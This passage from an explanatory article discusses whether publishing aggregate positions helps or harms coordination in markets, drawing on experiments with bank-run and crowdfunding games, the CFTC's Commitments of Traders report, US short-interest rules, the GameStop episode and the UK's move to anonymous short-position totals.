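In the bank-run game and a similar game about renewing loans, 82% of trials succeeded when agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. But the commitments were binding, so they protected the bank whether or not anyone saw the total. An experiment that hid the total from some groups could separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of the commitments themselves.

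Fu and colleagues also tested a crowdfunding game in which a project needed 14 units of money to start. After the first round, the average pool held only 6.3 units, yet 77% of the projects eventually started without special help. A low total did less harm here because backers got their money back if the project failed, so nobody had to pull out before the others.

### Position reports in practice

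Financial regulators already publish some totals, but these reach the public days or weeks late. The CFTC's *Commitments of Traders* report, published on Fridays, gives total futures and options positions as of Tuesday for groups such as dealers, asset managers and hedge funds, without naming individual traders. In August 2007, figures for Tuesday the 7th would have come out on Friday the 10th, after the worst losses at quantitative funds were over. Even if published sooner, the report would not have covered those funds' stock positions.

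The report is still weekly in 2026, although publication stopped for more than six weeks during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025. Researchers can use that gap to test whether trades become more crowded without the report. In 2009 Dwight Sanders, Scott Irwin and Robert Merrin found that traders' positions in agricultural futures mostly followed price changes and were of little use in forecasting them. That suggests the figures give readers little advantage, but it doesn't show whether publishing them prevents crowding.

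Twice a month, the American brokerage regulator FINRA publishes totals for shares that investors have sold short. The SEC adopted a rule in 2023 that would add monthly totals for large investment managers, covering positions of at least $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares. In August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects but left the rule in place. The SEC then postponed compliance until January 2028, so the new totals do not exist as of 2026.

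Publishing the total of short positions in a stock shows other short sellers when the trade is crowded. It also shows buyers how many shares short sellers would have to buy back if the price rose, so buyers could use it to coordinate a run on them. In January 2021, published short interest in GameStop, a video game retailer, was larger than the number of shares available to trade, and retail investors discussed this openly as they bought. SEC staff later found that short sellers' purchases were only a small part of the total buying, so the published figure may have mattered more because it drew attention to the stock than because short sellers had to buy shares back.

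The UK is moving from publishing named short positions to publishing anonymous totals. Under rules it inherited from the European Union, an investor whose net short position reaches 0.5% of a company's shares must disclose it publicly by name. Charles Jones, Adam Reed and William Waller found in 2016 that the European rules reduced short selling and made prices less informative, but also narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Stephan Jank, Christoph Roling and Esad Smajlbegovic found in 2021 that many investors kept their positions just below 0.5% to avoid disclosure.

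British legislation from January 2025 replaces investors' names with a single total for each company. The Financial Conduct Authority consulted on the details that October and planned to settle the rules in 2026. Anonymity should remove much of the reason to stay below 0.5%, because a published total doesn't reveal any one investor's strategy. The studies of named disclosure can't show whether anonymity will also reduce crowding.

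The British total will include only positions that investors must report privately, which start at 0.2% of a company's shares. If ten funds each held a short position of 0.19%, their combined position of 1.9% would be missing from the published total. The same would happen if thousands of AI agents took the same short position from small accounts. The *Commitments of Traders* report does include small traders' combined positions, which are calculated by subtracting large traders' positions from the market total.
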